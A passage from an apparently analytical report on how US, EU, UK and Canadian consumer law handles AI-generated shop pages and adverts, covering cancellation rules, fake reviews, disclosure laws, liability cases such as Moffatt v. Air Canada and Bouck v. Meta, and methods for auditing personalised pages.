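Much of the FTC's evidence came from Amazon's own staff, who had written about "accidental" sign-ups and urged executives to fix them. A shop that uses an AI model to write its checkout pages may have no such messages. The FTC doesn't need them to prove deception, but to obtain civil penalties it must show actual knowledge or knowledge fairly implied by the circumstances. A shop that could see many customers cancelling just after their first charge would struggle to claim it didn't know.

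### The cancellation rule that a court struck down

ROSCA requires a "simple" way to cancel but doesn't define "simple". In October 2024, the FTC announced a "click to cancel" rule that would have required cancelling to be at least as easy as signing up. An investigator could have checked compliance by comparing the two processes screen by screen.

The rule never took effect. On 8 July 2025, six days before businesses had to comply, a federal appeals court struck it down because the FTC had skipped a preliminary analysis required for rules whose economic impact exceeds $100 million. Rijo points out that the court ruled only on procedure, so the FTC could adopt a similar rule if it followed the right steps.

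The FTC has made little progress on a new negative option rule. In February 2026, it formally restored the previous version of its rule, according to Subscription Insider's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Click-to-Cancel Vacatur*. That version dates from 1973 and covers only schemes such as book clubs, which announce the next shipment and send it unless the customer declines. In March, the FTC asked for public comments on a new rule. Regulatory Oversight's *FTC Revives Negative Option Rulemaking* (2026) notes that the agency provided no draft text and asked whether a new rule was needed. Comments closed on 13 April, and the FTC does not seem to have published a draft since.

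The FTC still brings cases under ROSCA. On 2 October 2026, the agency and two states sued a contact lens retailer, alleging among other things that the company didn't adequately disclose how to cancel automatic refills, according to the law firm newsletter *Wiley Consumer Protection Download (October 13, 2026)*.

Since 1 October, New York City has also required subscriptions to be as easy to cancel as to start (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026, *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1*). A strict local rule can help people elsewhere, because a company may prefer one cancellation page for the whole country. But software that writes a page for each visitor makes it easy to let New Yorkers cancel on one screen while making everyone else go through five.

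### Invented and selected reviews

The FTC's rule on consumer reviews and testimonials, in force since October 2024, forbids businesses to create or sell reviews that misrepresent whether the reviewer exists, used the product or had the experience described. The FTC designed the rule to cover AI-generated reviews too. Businesses that knowingly break it risk civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation.

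In the United States, a trader who published the reviews that ChatGPT invented in the shoe-shop experiment would be attributing them to customers who didn't exist. If the shoe had never been on sale, the trader could hardly argue that the reviews might have been real.

The rule also affects how a shop tailors real reviews. The mattress shop can show Marta the reviews that mention bad backs, including the critical ones. But it breaks the rule if its software hides the critical ones to make her more likely to buy and the review page implies that she is seeing all or most of the reviews, even if every review is real.

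### New York's two disclosure laws

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act applies when an algorithm uses a customer's personal data to set a price. The seller must display the sentence "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". The state doesn't ban the practice, and a seller doesn't have to explain which data it used.

The National Retail Federation, a trade group, sued before New York could enforce the law. It argued that the law forces retailers to express a "misleading and controverted government-scripted opinion", violating their right to free speech (National Retail Federation, 2025). Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed the case in October 2025. He ruled that the notice reasonably serves the state's interest in helping consumers understand how sellers set prices (Dabo, 2025, *Court rejects retailers' bid to block New York surveillance pricing law*). The ruling also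 ended a pause in enforcement (Loeb & Loeb, *Now Enforceable in New York*).

The retailers appealed, and the case was still pending in February 2026. The outcome depends largely on how strictly the judges examine the law. American courts are fairly lenient when a state makes sellers disclose plain facts, but much stricter when it makes them express opinions. The conservative legal group WLF argues in *National Retail Federation v. James* (2026) that Rakoff applied the wrong standard and that New York hadn't shown any public harm. The privacy group EPIC (2026) filed a brief supporting the law.

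The notice is literally true wherever the law requires it, which helps the state, but the retailers have a point about the impression it gives. If the mattress shop sold in New York, Marta would see the notice beside her €550 price and Tom would see the same one beside his €330 price. Neither would learn whether the data had raised or lowered the price, and Tom might mistake a discount for a bad deal. The shop could make the notice more useful to both of them by adding the standard price.

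New York's other law requires advertisers to disclose conspicuously when an advert contains a "synthetic performer". Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York State of Mind* (2026) explains that this means a digitally created figure intended to look like a human performer but not recognisable as any real person. For example, a mattress advert needs a disclosure if it shows an AI-generated woman stretching after a night's sleep, but not if it only shows a generated drawing of the foam layers.

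The governor signed this law on 11 December 2025 and it took effect on 9 June 2026, according to Cooley's *New York Enacts ‘Synthetic Performer’ Disclosure Law for Advertisements* (2026). The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. These amounts are small for a national advert, but a platform can generate a thousand versions of one. The total penalty would be almost $5 million if each version counted as a separate violation, but $1,000 if the whole campaign counted as one. McDermott's *New York’s synthetic performer disclosure law* adds that the law doesn't expressly let consumers sue, so enforcement will probably fall to the state.

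The federal government could interfere with these laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. Hilfer (2026), in *New York Regulates AI-Generated and Posthumous Images*, warned that the order left the future of the synthetic performer law unclear. But a president can't repeal a state law by executive order; Congress would have to override it, or a court would have to find it invalid. The law took effect on schedule, and Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026) still described it as in force at the end of August. The pricing law may be a less obvious target, because it applies to any algorithm that uses personal data, however simple.

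### Britain's new law and its first fines

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 replaced the regulations that had applied the UCPD in Britain. It keeps most of the directive's tests, including the average consumer test. Its main consumer provisions took effect in April 2025, but a separate chapter on subscriptions, which requires reminders and easier cancellation, did not start then.

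The Act bans fake reviews outright. It also requires traders to give the full price, including unavoidable fees, when they invite people to buy something. A trader who leaves out one of these fees breaks the law even if the omission would not have changed any buyer's decision.

The Act's description of vulnerable consumers may be its most important change for tailored pages. It lists health, age, credulity and people's circumstances among the causes of vulnerability. Grief and debt fit this wording more easily than the UCPD's list, and unlike the EU's proposed regulation, the Act does not require the circumstances to be grave. As under the UCPD, the trader must have been able to foresee the effect. A shop whose software selects customers in debt would find it hard to deny that it could.

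The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) used to have to take traders to court. It can now decide for itself whether they have broken consumer law and fine them, as Van Bael & Bellis' *First CMA Consumer Fine Shows Commitment to Enforce New Regime* (2026) explains. The maximum fine is 10% of turnover. The first fine, of £473,000, went to Euro Car Parks for failing to answer requests for information. The company appealed. CMS's *Car park operator gets a ticket* points out that the CMA didn't appear to have opened an investigation into whether the company had broken consumer law.

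The first fine for an actual breach came in April 2026. According to Mondaq's *Hidden Fees, Heavy Fines*, the AA and BSM driving schools had left a compulsory booking fee out of their online prices until the final stage of checkout. Their owner agreed to pay £4.2 million and refund more than £760,000.

The British fine was about five and a half times the refunds, whereas Amazon's penalty was two-thirds of its refunds. On the rough assumption that the refunds equal what each company gained, the practice would have lost the driving schools money on average if the chance of detection was above about 15%. For Amazon, the chance would have had to be above 60%. So although Amazon paid far more in total, the British fine was a much stronger deterrent in proportion to the money involved.

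Detection is still unlikely for a typical small shop. Gordons' *CMA reflects on its launch of direct consumer enforcement* (2026) reports that the CMA opened investigations into only 14 businesses and sent 157 advisory and warning letters in the first year. Osborne Clarke's *CMA issues first fines under its new UK direct consumer enforcement powers* (2026) notes that the CMA has also targeted charges that customers were opted into automatically. A trader whose model adds pre-ticked boxes therefore has reason to check them.

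These first cases were about fees and unanswered letters, not AI-written text. The CMA's most useful advice for such text is its guidance on urgency claims, described earlier.

### Advertising self-regulation

The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) enforces codes that the British advertising industry writes through the Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP). It can tell an advertiser to withdraw an advert and can publicise its ruling, but it can't impose fines.

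The ASA's *AI and Deepfakes* explains that the advertising code applies to an advert regardless of how it was made. Stevens & Bolton's *Deepfakes, AI and advertising* (2026) says that advertisers remain responsible even when an algorithm or automated platform created the advert. So a small shop can't avoid a ruling against it by showing that a platform rewrote its headline.

An ASA ruling against Superdry, a clothing company, suggests how a rewritten headline could cause trouble. Mondaq's *After the ASA Upholds Complaints Against Nike, Lacoste and Superdry* describes how the ASA found that the company had made an absolute environmental claim that its evidence about materials couldn't support. Suppose the mattress shop's page says that the cover is 60% recycled polyester, and a platform shortens this to "sustainable mattresses". The shop would have proof of the first claim but perhaps not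 the second.

### Whether a disclosure cures a misleading page

American and British regulators reach similar answers to this question in different ways. The FTC judges an advert by its overall impression, so a disclosure helps only if people notice it and it corrects what they would otherwise believe. In October 2026, the FTC sent letters warning 24 large healthcare companies that a price disclosure can be deceptive if it leaves out some fees. According to the Wiley newsletter, the FTC also wrote that complying with another agency's price rules was no defence. By the same reasoning, a shop that displays New York's pricing notice could still deceive people about the price.

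CAP suggests that advertisers ask whether the audience would be misled if they didn't disclose the use of AI, and if so, whether the disclosure would clarify the message or contradict it. RPC's *CAP issues guidance on use of AI in ads* reports CAP's view that disclosing AI is very unlikely to correct a fundamentally misleading message. For example, an AI-generated image that exaggerates the effect of a cosmetic still misleads people about the cosmetic, even if it is labelled as AI-generated. According to Wiggin, CAP accepts that disclosure can prevent people from being misled in other cases, such as a deepfake that the advert clearly presents as a joke.

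Marta's page misled her because it mentioned the €40 collection charge only in the last line. The label "AI wrote this page for you" would satisfy neither regulator, because she would still think the trial was free. Putting "Collection costs €40" beside the trial button would probably satisfy both, even without mentioning AI. No label would fix the "only 2 left" claim. A note giving the real stock of 58 would contradict it, so the shop would have to remove the claim.

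The systems differ more on when a seller must disclose something even when nothing is misleading. New York requires its notices whether or not anybody would be deceived. Britain has no general duty to label AI-made adverts, and it didn't adopt the EU's duty to disclose personalised prices, which took effect after Britain had left the EU. A British shop that charged Marta €150 more than the standard price would have to consider whether not telling her was a misleading omission. The New York rule is easier to follow and enforce, but it can require the same notice on harmless and harmful pages.

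Disclosure helps least when consumers aren't mistaken about anything. Impatient subscribers facing five cancellation screens know they are meant to discourage cancelling, and a message that software has personalised the screens would only give them more to read. ROSCA's requirement for a simple way to cancel and the British rules on aggressive practices apply whatever the screens disclose.

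## Who answers for a page that no person wrote

Suppose an authority finds the false notice "only 2 left" on the mattress shop's page and asks who put it there. The owner says a website builder generated the page overnight and nobody at the shop read it. The builder's staff never saw it either, and the company that developed the model has never heard of the shop.

According to one argument, people are to blame for a false claim only if they knew about it. Nobody read the page, so nobody knew about the claim, and therefore nobody is to blame. Philosophers call this apparent result a responsibility gap.

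Often nobody will have read a page that software wrote for one visitor, but much of consumer law can assign blame without proof that anyone knew what the page said. People may apply a different standard to a friend who repeats a rumour, and blame the friend only for what they knew.

### Liability without knowledge

In 2010, a Hungarian cable television customer called Szabó wanted to cancel on the last day he had paid for, so he asked his provider, UPC, which period his bill covered. UPC gave the end date as 10 February 2011 instead of 10 January, apparently because somebody had typed 2 instead of 1 for the month. He cancelled for the wrong date, and UPC billed him for another 5,243 forints (about €20). The consumer authority fined UPC 25,000 forints. A Budapest court cancelled the fine because UPC had made a single clerical error and hadn't meant to mislead anyone.

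In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), the Court of Justice of the EU rejected that reasoning. Under the UCPD, false information given once to one customer can be a misleading commercial practice, even if the trader was neither dishonest nor careless. It made no difference that Szabó could have found the right date elsewhere or that he lost very little. The judges added that if the law required several victims, each consumer would have to prove that the company had harmed other people, which is extremely difficult. That proof would be harder still if software had written each victim a different page.

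A false sentence on a page that only Marta sees can therefore break EU law. The owner's excuse may still reduce the fine, because the Court of Justice of the EU allowed countries to consider intention, frequency and harm when they set penalties.

A Canadian case had a similar result, but for different reasons. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot said that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. It also linked to a page saying that the airline didn't accept claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, and Air Canada later refused to refund the difference.

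In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission", because a chatbot is just part of a company's website. Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

This decision rests on negligence, although it is sometimes read as making companies automatically liable for their chatbots. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have had a defence, though not under the rule in the Hungarian case. Even so, negligence law doesn't require anyone to have known about the false statement. A shop that publishes pages nobody has read or tested can be negligent for failing to check them.

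Part of the gap remains because some penalties, including the FTC's civil penalties, depend on knowledge. A person who helps with somebody else's fraud is also usually liable only if they knew about it. A trader can therefore reduce its exposure to these penalties by not checking its pages. That is a bad incentive, but it doesn't show that nobody is responsible.

### Three pages that go wrong

Courts and legislators also have to decide whether to hold the trader, the advertising platform, the website builder or the model's developer responsible. Economists who study law often recommend placing the cost of an accident on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply, but that isn't always the party consumer law holds responsible first.

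Suppose a baker publishes a page from an AI website builder without reading it, and the page says "Over 2,000 happy customers", although the bakery opened last week. In a second case, the mattress shop writes an advert that says "100-night trial, €40 collection fee", and an advertising platform shortens it to "Free 100-night trial". In a third, a platform replaces the shop's landing page with its own, as in Google's patent, and the new page falsely says that physiotherapists recommend the mattress.

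| False claim | Who is liable | Who can prevent it most cheaply | Who can show where it came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Over 2,000 happy customers" | The baker, and perhaps the builder | The builder | The builder |
| "Free 100-night trial" | The shop, and probably the platform | The platform | The platform, though the shop has its original text |
| "Recommended by physiotherapists" | The platform, and the shop if it agreed to the service | The platform | The platform |

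The baker is liable because the page promotes the bakery and the claim is false. The baker could have read the page in a few minutes. But if 10,000 small traders each spend 15 minutes checking for invented customer numbers, they spend 2,500 hours in total, while a programmer at the builder might need a month to make the software leave the number blank unless the trader supplies one. The baker can more easily check facts that only the baker knows, such as whether the bread contains nuts.

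An authority may also be able to pursue the builder or the platform, because the UCPD treats anyone acting on a trader's behalf as a trader. A platform that rewrites a shop's advert and shows it to buyers fits this description fairly well. A builder that only sells software to the baker fits it less well, and the model's developer hardly fits it at all, because it has no dealings with the bakery.

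Whether the shop is responsible for the physiotherapists' claim depends on what it agreed to. If it had signed up for replacement pages, the platform would be promoting the mattress on the shop's behalf. If it had never heard of them, it would be odd to call the page the shop's commercial practice.

The buyer usually has only a screenshot, while the company that ran the model may have the instructions, the data and every draft. In Moffatt v. Air Canada, the airline was best placed to show what the reduced fare would have been but gave no evidence. The Civil Resolution Tribunal inferred that the missing evidence wouldn't have helped the airline and accepted Moffatt's figure. A court could draw the same inference against a platform that failed to produce its records, but only if the platform was a party to the case.

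### Section 230 and adverts that Meta helped to write

In the United States, a platform's main defence is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars anyone from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information provided by "another information content provider". An information content provider is anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. A platform that helps to create an advert can therefore count as a provider itself and lose the defence. To decide this, courts in the western states ask whether the platform materially contributed to what made the content illegal.

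On 24 March 2026, a federal judge in California applied this test to generated adverts in *Bouck v. Meta*. Investors had clicked on Facebook and Instagram adverts for fake investment groups, then lost money on shares in a Chinese company. Some of the adverts showed Savita Subramanian, a well-known strategist at Bank of America, and the scammers ran at least 86 variations of these. The investors said the scammers had used Meta's tools, including one that generates text and images.

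The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reproduces much of a ruling in which a judge refused to dismiss a case against Meta under Section 230. The judge relied partly on an experiment by a Reuters journalist, who had asked Meta's tool for an advert about "making 10% weekly returns". The tool also produced lines the journalist hadn't written, including a promise of "steady weekly income with our proven system". The judge accepted that the tool wouldn't have written such things without a prompt from scammers, but he considered the words Meta's own creation.

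On the same day, the same judge dismissed a similar case, *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The plaintiffs were financial professionals whose names and faces scammers had used in adverts. They complained only that Meta's software had spread the adverts, not that Meta had helped to create them. Section 230 covers that kind of promotion, because the tools were neutral and the scammers supplied all the content.

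Together, the rulings suggest that a platform is protected when it chooses who sees an advert saying "100-night trial, €40 collection fee", but not when it adds the word "free". Goldman (2026) reads *Bouck* similarly in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, arguing that the defence covers text a model copies but not text it invents. Google's text customization both copies and invents text, so the defence might cover one sentence of an advert but not the next.

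The lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter disagree. They would treat a generative tool as neutral, like software that suggests keywords, because its output depends on what the user types and it works the same way for honest and dishonest advertisers. This argument is reasonable when a scammer asks for a false promise and gets it. It is much weaker for the mattress shop, which supplied a true sentence, because a tool that works the same way for everyone may still be the only source of a particular falsehood.

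Baran and colleagues also worry about the word "creation". A platform that only contributes to somebody else's false advert is usually liable only if it knew about the wrongdoing, but one that counts as the creator can face some claims, such as false advertising under the federal Lanham Act, without proof of knowledge or intent. They think the judge could have refused Section 230 protection without treating the platform as a creator.

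### What an automated reviewer knows

The investors also accused Meta of knowingly helping the fraud. Meta replied that its review of adverts relied heavily on software, which might miss violations. This argument uses the responsibility gap as a legal defence, and the judge called it "confounding". He said Meta had chosen to use software, so it couldn't use that choice to claim it didn't know what was in the adverts. He thought a jury could infer that Meta knew about the fraud because the adverts were absurd at first glance, promising daily returns several times what American shares usually earn in a year.

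Tushnet (2026), in *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, objects that Meta did not actually know about these particular adverts, that the ruling treats general knowledge of fraud as specific knowledge, and that it puts a company that screens adverts automatically in a worse position than one that doesn't screen them. Goldman likewise thinks the judge dealt too quickly with the question of when a machine "knows" something.

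Tushnet makes a good point about incentives, since a rule that discourages screening would harm buyers. But the judge also suggested that Meta might have gained knowledge earlier, when a scammer asked its tool for an advert with a celebrity, a secret chat group and enormous profits. A platform couldn't avoid that risk by dropping its review. Neither theory would help much with "Free 100-night trial", which looks like thousands of honest adverts. A reviewer would have to compare it with the shop's own text to see that it was false.

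### After the immunity ruling

The investors in *Bouck* still lost. In June 2026, the judge dismissed their case because a federal law bars state-law claims of this kind over false statements that led people to buy shares. Meta successfully argued that if it had helped to write the adverts, the case was about its own false statements and so fell under that law. Another judge dismissed two similar cases in July for the same reason.

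No such law protects an advert for a mattress, so the March reasoning could matter more for ordinary shopping than it did for the investors. But it comes from a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, who assumed that the investors' allegations were true, and other courts don't have to follow it. The ruling also shows that even when a platform loses its immunity, a buyer still has to prove that it broke some other law to hold it liable.

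Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* notes that no court had explicitly extended Section 230 to the output of generative AI. A lawyer quoted by Fortune (2025) thought the law "almost certainly" doesn't cover it. Congress hasn't settled the matter, and a 2023 bill to exclude generative AI from Section 230 failed in the Senate.

An appeal ruling in August 2026 made the defence less useful in practice. According to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Section 230 can be a defence to liability but doesn't give immunity from being sued. A platform that fails to get a case dismissed under Section 230 therefore can't appeal immediately. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, argues that this will burden large and small services with long,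 expensive lawsuits over what their users say. However, a buyer with only a screenshot may be able to obtain the platform's records if the case continues.

### The European hosting exemption

The EU's equivalent is narrower. Under Article 6 of the DSA, a company that stores information supplied by its users isn't liable for it as long as the company doesn't know that the information is illegal and acts quickly once it does. Matheson's *CJEU clarifies the limits of the hosting safe harbour for online platforms* explains that the exemption is for passive hosts. A company can lose the exemption if it takes an active role that gives it knowledge of the content or control over it.

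On 16 June 2026, the Court of Justice ruled on this in a case involving Coyote System, a navigation service that passes on drivers' reports of roadside checks. Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* reports that the Court treated knowledge and control as separate. A company can therefore control content, and lose the exemption, without knowing that any specific item is illegal. That closes much of the responsibility gap for platforms, because a platform can control content that nobody there has read.

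Dreyfus' *Online platform liability and algorithms* (2026) concludes that the liability analysis changes when a system promotes, hides or modifies information according to criteria that its operator programmed. Changing "€40 collection fee" to "free" is clearly a modification. The ruling may even cover platforms that only promote adverts, which American law protected in *Suddeth*. The ruling formally concerns the law that the DSA replaced, but the liability exemptions in the two laws are very similar.

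*New EU Court of Justice Ruling on Platform Liability* argues that the ruling could upset the balance that keeps platforms from censoring their users, since a platform that risks liability for everything it ranks may delete whatever looks doubtful. This concern is serious for forum posts but weaker for an advert that the platform has rewritten, because the platform can avoid the risk by leaving the advertiser's words unchanged.

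Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, linked publishing businesses to a scam. In May 2026, a regional court in Munich held that such summaries are Google's own content, so Google can't rely on the DSA's exemptions (LG München I, 2026). According to TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*, the summary made claims that appeared in none of the search results. The top result was a law firm's warning that didn't mention the publishers.

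The court also considered who could have prevented the harm. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports that the court found Google could have checked the summary against the sources without contacting anyone, but didn't, even after the publishers complained. A platform that shortens a shop's advert can check its version more easily, because there is only one source.

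Google told Xpert.Digital (2026) that it disagreed with the ruling and planned to appeal. The case concerned the reputation of businesses, not misled buyers. Days later, a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims over AI search results. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* describes the two courts' views of the search engine's role as markedly different. Still, the case for holding a platform responsible would be stronger for a replacement landing page than for a search summary, because the platform would write the whole page to sell something.

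### What contract terms can shift

Platforms also protect themselves by contract. The terms that Meta produced in *Suddeth* impose many duties on advertisers, such as not using deceptive practices to promote their products. They give Meta the right to reject or remove any advert, but the judge found no promise that Meta would do anything specific about fraudulent ones.

A platform's terms may go further and say that the advertiser is responsible for all text in its adverts, including text that the platform's tools generate. That clause binds the mattress shop and the platform. A buyer who believed "Free 100-night trial" never agreed to it, and an authority can still pursue whichever company broke the law. But if the clause requires the shop to cover the platform's losses, the platform can pass its fines and legal costs on to the shop, as far as the law allows.

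This moves the cost away from the platform, which could have prevented the mistake by checking the new wording before publication. The shop may see that wording only in a report, after customers have read it. A large retailer might negotiate a clause that makes the platform pay for mistakes in any text the retailer didn't approve. A baker has to accept the standard terms, so the practical protection is to turn the feature off.

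A platform's terms can occasionally support a claim against it. In September 2025, another judge in the same Californian court let a claim over scam adverts proceed because Meta had stated in its terms that it takes "appropriate" action against harmful content. Goldman (2025) strongly criticises the decision in *Court Fetishizes Facebook’s TOS Statement That It Takes “Appropriate” Content Moderation Actions*. In January 2026, the judge allowed Meta to ask for an early appeal. If the decision stands, lawyers may advise platforms to promise their users even less.

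### Rytr and the invented reviews

Companies that provide website builders and writing tools are further from the buyer than advertising platforms are, because they don't usually choose who sees the result. The main American case about such companies concerned Rytr, whose AI writing assistant had 43 uses, from emails to story plots. One use, introduced in 2021, was writing reviews. A subscriber entered a few keywords and chose a tone, and the tool produced up to three drafts.

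In September 2024, the FTC accused Rytr of giving its subscribers the means to deceive people. According to the FTC, the reviews Rytr drafted contained specific details unrelated to anything the subscriber had typed, so they would almost certainly be false if published. Rytr settled, and that December the FTC banned it from offering any service for generating reviews.

The two commissioners who voted against the case pointed out a major weakness in it. Melissa Holyoak's dissent in the Federal Register (2024) explains that the FTC never alleged that anybody had posted a draft. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) stressed that reviews were only one of the tool's many uses. The FTC, by then chaired by Ferguson, cancelled the ban on 22 December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) reports that the agency cited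 both President Trump's plan for removing burdens on AI and the weakness of the original complaint.

The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* lists three situations in which a supplier can be responsible for a customer's deception: the supplier provides the deceptive marketing material, sells something inherently deceptive, or knows (or has reason to know) that the customer will use the product to break the law. The FTC decided that Rytr fitted none of these. It repeated Ferguson's comparison with the makers of pencils, printers and billboards, whose products can also be used for false advertising.

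The comparison with a pencil is right in that both tools have honest uses, but an AI writing tool can also make up details. If a customer asks for a review of a shoe and the tool adds that the shoe stayed comfortable after six months, the tool has supplied the false statement. The FTC attributed such text to Rytr's customers, while the judge in *Bouck* attributed similar text to Meta. The results are easier to reconcile than the reasoning, because Meta's adverts had reached real people, whereas the FTC could not show that Rytr's drafts had.

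The FTC might have had a stronger case if it had focused on the heaviest users. According to Holyoak's dissent, 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 draft reviews. Someone writing ten honest reviews a day would need nearly three years to reach that total. Rytr therefore had reason to suspect some customers of misusing the service, but the complaint didn't show how they had used the drafts or over what period they had generated them.

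### Fake shops and general tools

Criminals also use website builders to make fake shops that copy a known brand, advertise huge discounts, take payment and send nothing. The person who ordered the site is responsible, because they intended the fraud. But they have usually disappeared by the time buyers complain, and authorities can then find only the companies that provided the website builder, the hosting and the payment service.

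The case against making builders answer for such sites is that they can't inspect every customer's warehouse. If they had to pay for each fraud, they would charge honest shops more and refuse risky-looking ones, such as new businesses without a trading record. The user also chose what to do with the tool. Courts sometimes reason this way about AI agents. As Scannell and Casey describe, an American appeals court held in August 2026, on the evidence before it, that when Perplexity's shopping agent visits Amazon, the user who directs the agent is the one accessing Amazon's systems.

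However, a builder can see patterns that no buyer can, such as one account opening forty shops in a week or a new customer asking for a page that imitates a famous brand. If it bears none of the losses from fraud, it has little reason to act on this information. Lekas, who writes for a software trade association, accepts that the FTC has traditionally been able to act against tools designed to deceive. He objects to extending that power to tools with lawful uses, because this leaves the limits of liability unclear.

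A workable limit would be to hold builders responsible for what their own software adds and for frauds they had good reason to suspect. A builder would answer for "Over 2,000 happy customers", which the baker never typed, but not for a false claim that the baker typed and the software only formatted. It would also answer for a fake shop if it ignored credible complaints. Much of this already follows from the FTC's list and the European hosting exemption. It is unsettled whether words that a model invents count as the builder's, but *Bouck* and the Munich ruling are early signs that they may.

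### What product liability leaves out

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products without proof of fault. It expressly includes software and AI systems, and it covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It compensates people for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost or corrupted data, but not for purely financial loss, such as the €40 a buyer pays for collection after reading "Free 100-night trial".

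The directive also distinguishes software, which can be a defective product, from the content of a digital file, which is not a product. Even if a false page led to an injury, the buyer might have to argue that the software that wrote it was defective, or that the page's description made the mattress less safe than people were entitled to expect.

In 2025, the European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate law that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to prove fault. Misled buyers therefore have to rely mainly on consumer law. Since 2022, the UCPD has required EU countries to give them remedies such as compensation, a price reduction or the right to end the contract. The buyer can normally claim these from the shop, even if the platform wrote the false words. The shop then has to try to recover the money from the platform under a contract that the platform drafted.

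## Finding and preventing deception when every visitor sees a different page

When a shop showed everyone the same page, a dated screenshot was good evidence of what thousands of customers saw. If software generates each page, a screenshot shows only what one visitor saw once. That can still establish a breach, because the EU's Court of Justice held in the Hungarian cable case that one false statement to one customer can be enough. But it doesn't show how many people the shop misled, which can affect the fine and whether a busy authority takes the case. Similarly, an inspector who opens the site and sees an honest page learns little about what other visitors see.

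### How many visits an inspector needs

Suppose 1% of the mattress shop's pages carry a false claim. An inspector who makes 100 independent visits still has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of never seeing it. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the inspector needs 299 visits (ln 0.05 / ln 0.99, rounded up). For other rates, the number of visits needed for a 95% chance is roughly 3 divided by the rate. A claim on one page in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 visits, yet on a site with a million visitors it would reach about 1,000 people.

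Visits are independent only if each could produce a different page. If the shop prepares 20 pages in advance and shows every laptop user the same one, 299 visits from a laptop reveal no more than one visit would. The inspector also has to recognise the claim as false. "Only 2 left" looks the same whether the warehouse holds two mattresses or 58, though the inspector may be able to check by trying to put three in the basket.

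Targeting makes deception much harder to detect. Suppose the shop shows the false claim only to the one visitor in 20 who its software predicts will panic, and only on a fifth of the pages those visitors see. The overall rate is still 1%. An inspector whose browser has no history may never fall into that group, and would then find nothing in 299 visits or any larger number. An inspector who imitated the right kind of visitor would need only 14 visits, because the chance of missing the claim every time would be 0.8¹⁴, or about 4%.

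The difficulty is knowing whom to imitate. Ten yes-or-no characteristics make 1,024 possible profiles, and 14 visits for each comes to more than 14,000.

### Evidence that outsiders can collect

Researchers can set up test accounts that differ in one respect, such as the search phrase or the time of day, and compare the pages each account sees. Because the researchers control the difference, repeated visits can show that a particular signal changes what the shop displays. Test accounts can't show how many real customers saw each version, and it is hard to give them a realistic history of bereavement or ten years of purchases.

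AI agents could make such tests cheaper. Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand (2026), in *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*, sent an agent running on GPT-5 to the websites of 456 data brokers, companies that trade in personal data. The agent looked for how to request a copy of one's own data and recorded any dark patterns, with screenshots, page code and video as evidence. On 100 sites that people had already examined, it correctly judged whether a pattern was present 86.7% of the time when given worked examples, and 70.8% when given only definitions.

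The agent was much weaker at detecting hidden information, finding 40.5% of it. The mattress shop used a similar trick when it put a €40 charge in the last line of a page. If 1% of pages hid such a charge and the agent noticed it on 40.5% of those pages, an inspector would need 739 visits instead of 299.

The agent also failed to complete about a fifth of the procedures. Roughly a quarter of those failures came from security barriers such as CAPTCHAs, puzzles that websites use to block automated visitors. Sun and colleagues did not disguise their agent, for ethical reasons. But a shop that can recognise an inspector's software can also show it an honest page, so if an undisguised agent finds no deception, that is only weak evidence that other visitors see none.

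Data donation avoids this because real customers install a browser add-on that saves the pages they see, or send in screenshots. These include pages that depend on customer histories nobody could fake. The Instacart experiment used a related method, but more than half of its volunteers didn't provide complete data. Volunteers also differ from other shoppers. People in debt, for example, may be likely targets but unlikely to share their browsing histories. Even with a large collection of pages, investigators can't tell why the shop's software chose them.

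Advert archives cover an earlier stage of the purchase. The DSA requires the largest platforms and search engines to publish the adverts they have carried, along with who paid for them, the main targeting criteria and the number of people reached. An archive could show that a platform ran the advert "Free 100-night trial" for a shop that charges for collection, but it doesn't contain the shop's own landing pages.

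If a shop has kept logs, an authority can legally demand them to answer questions that the other methods leave open. For example, it could count every page that showed "only 2 left" while the stock figure was higher, without any sampling. But the authority needs grounds for the demand and staff to read the logs, and even Britain's CMA, with its new powers, investigates few businesses. Test accounts and donated pages are therefore most useful for deciding which traders to ask.

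### What a useful log contains

For Marta's page, the log might contain the following.

| Record | Entry for Marta | What an investigator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Data about the visitor | Phone, 11.40 p.m., "mattress for bad back" | Whether the shop used sensitive data or a weak moment |
| Product data at that moment | €400, 58 in stock, €40 collection charge | Whether the claims were true |
| Model | Name, version and settings | Whether the problem began with an update |
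| Instruction | Full text, including any sales goals | Whether anyone asked for pressure |
| Page as shown | Final code and images, after automatic corrections | What Marta could see |
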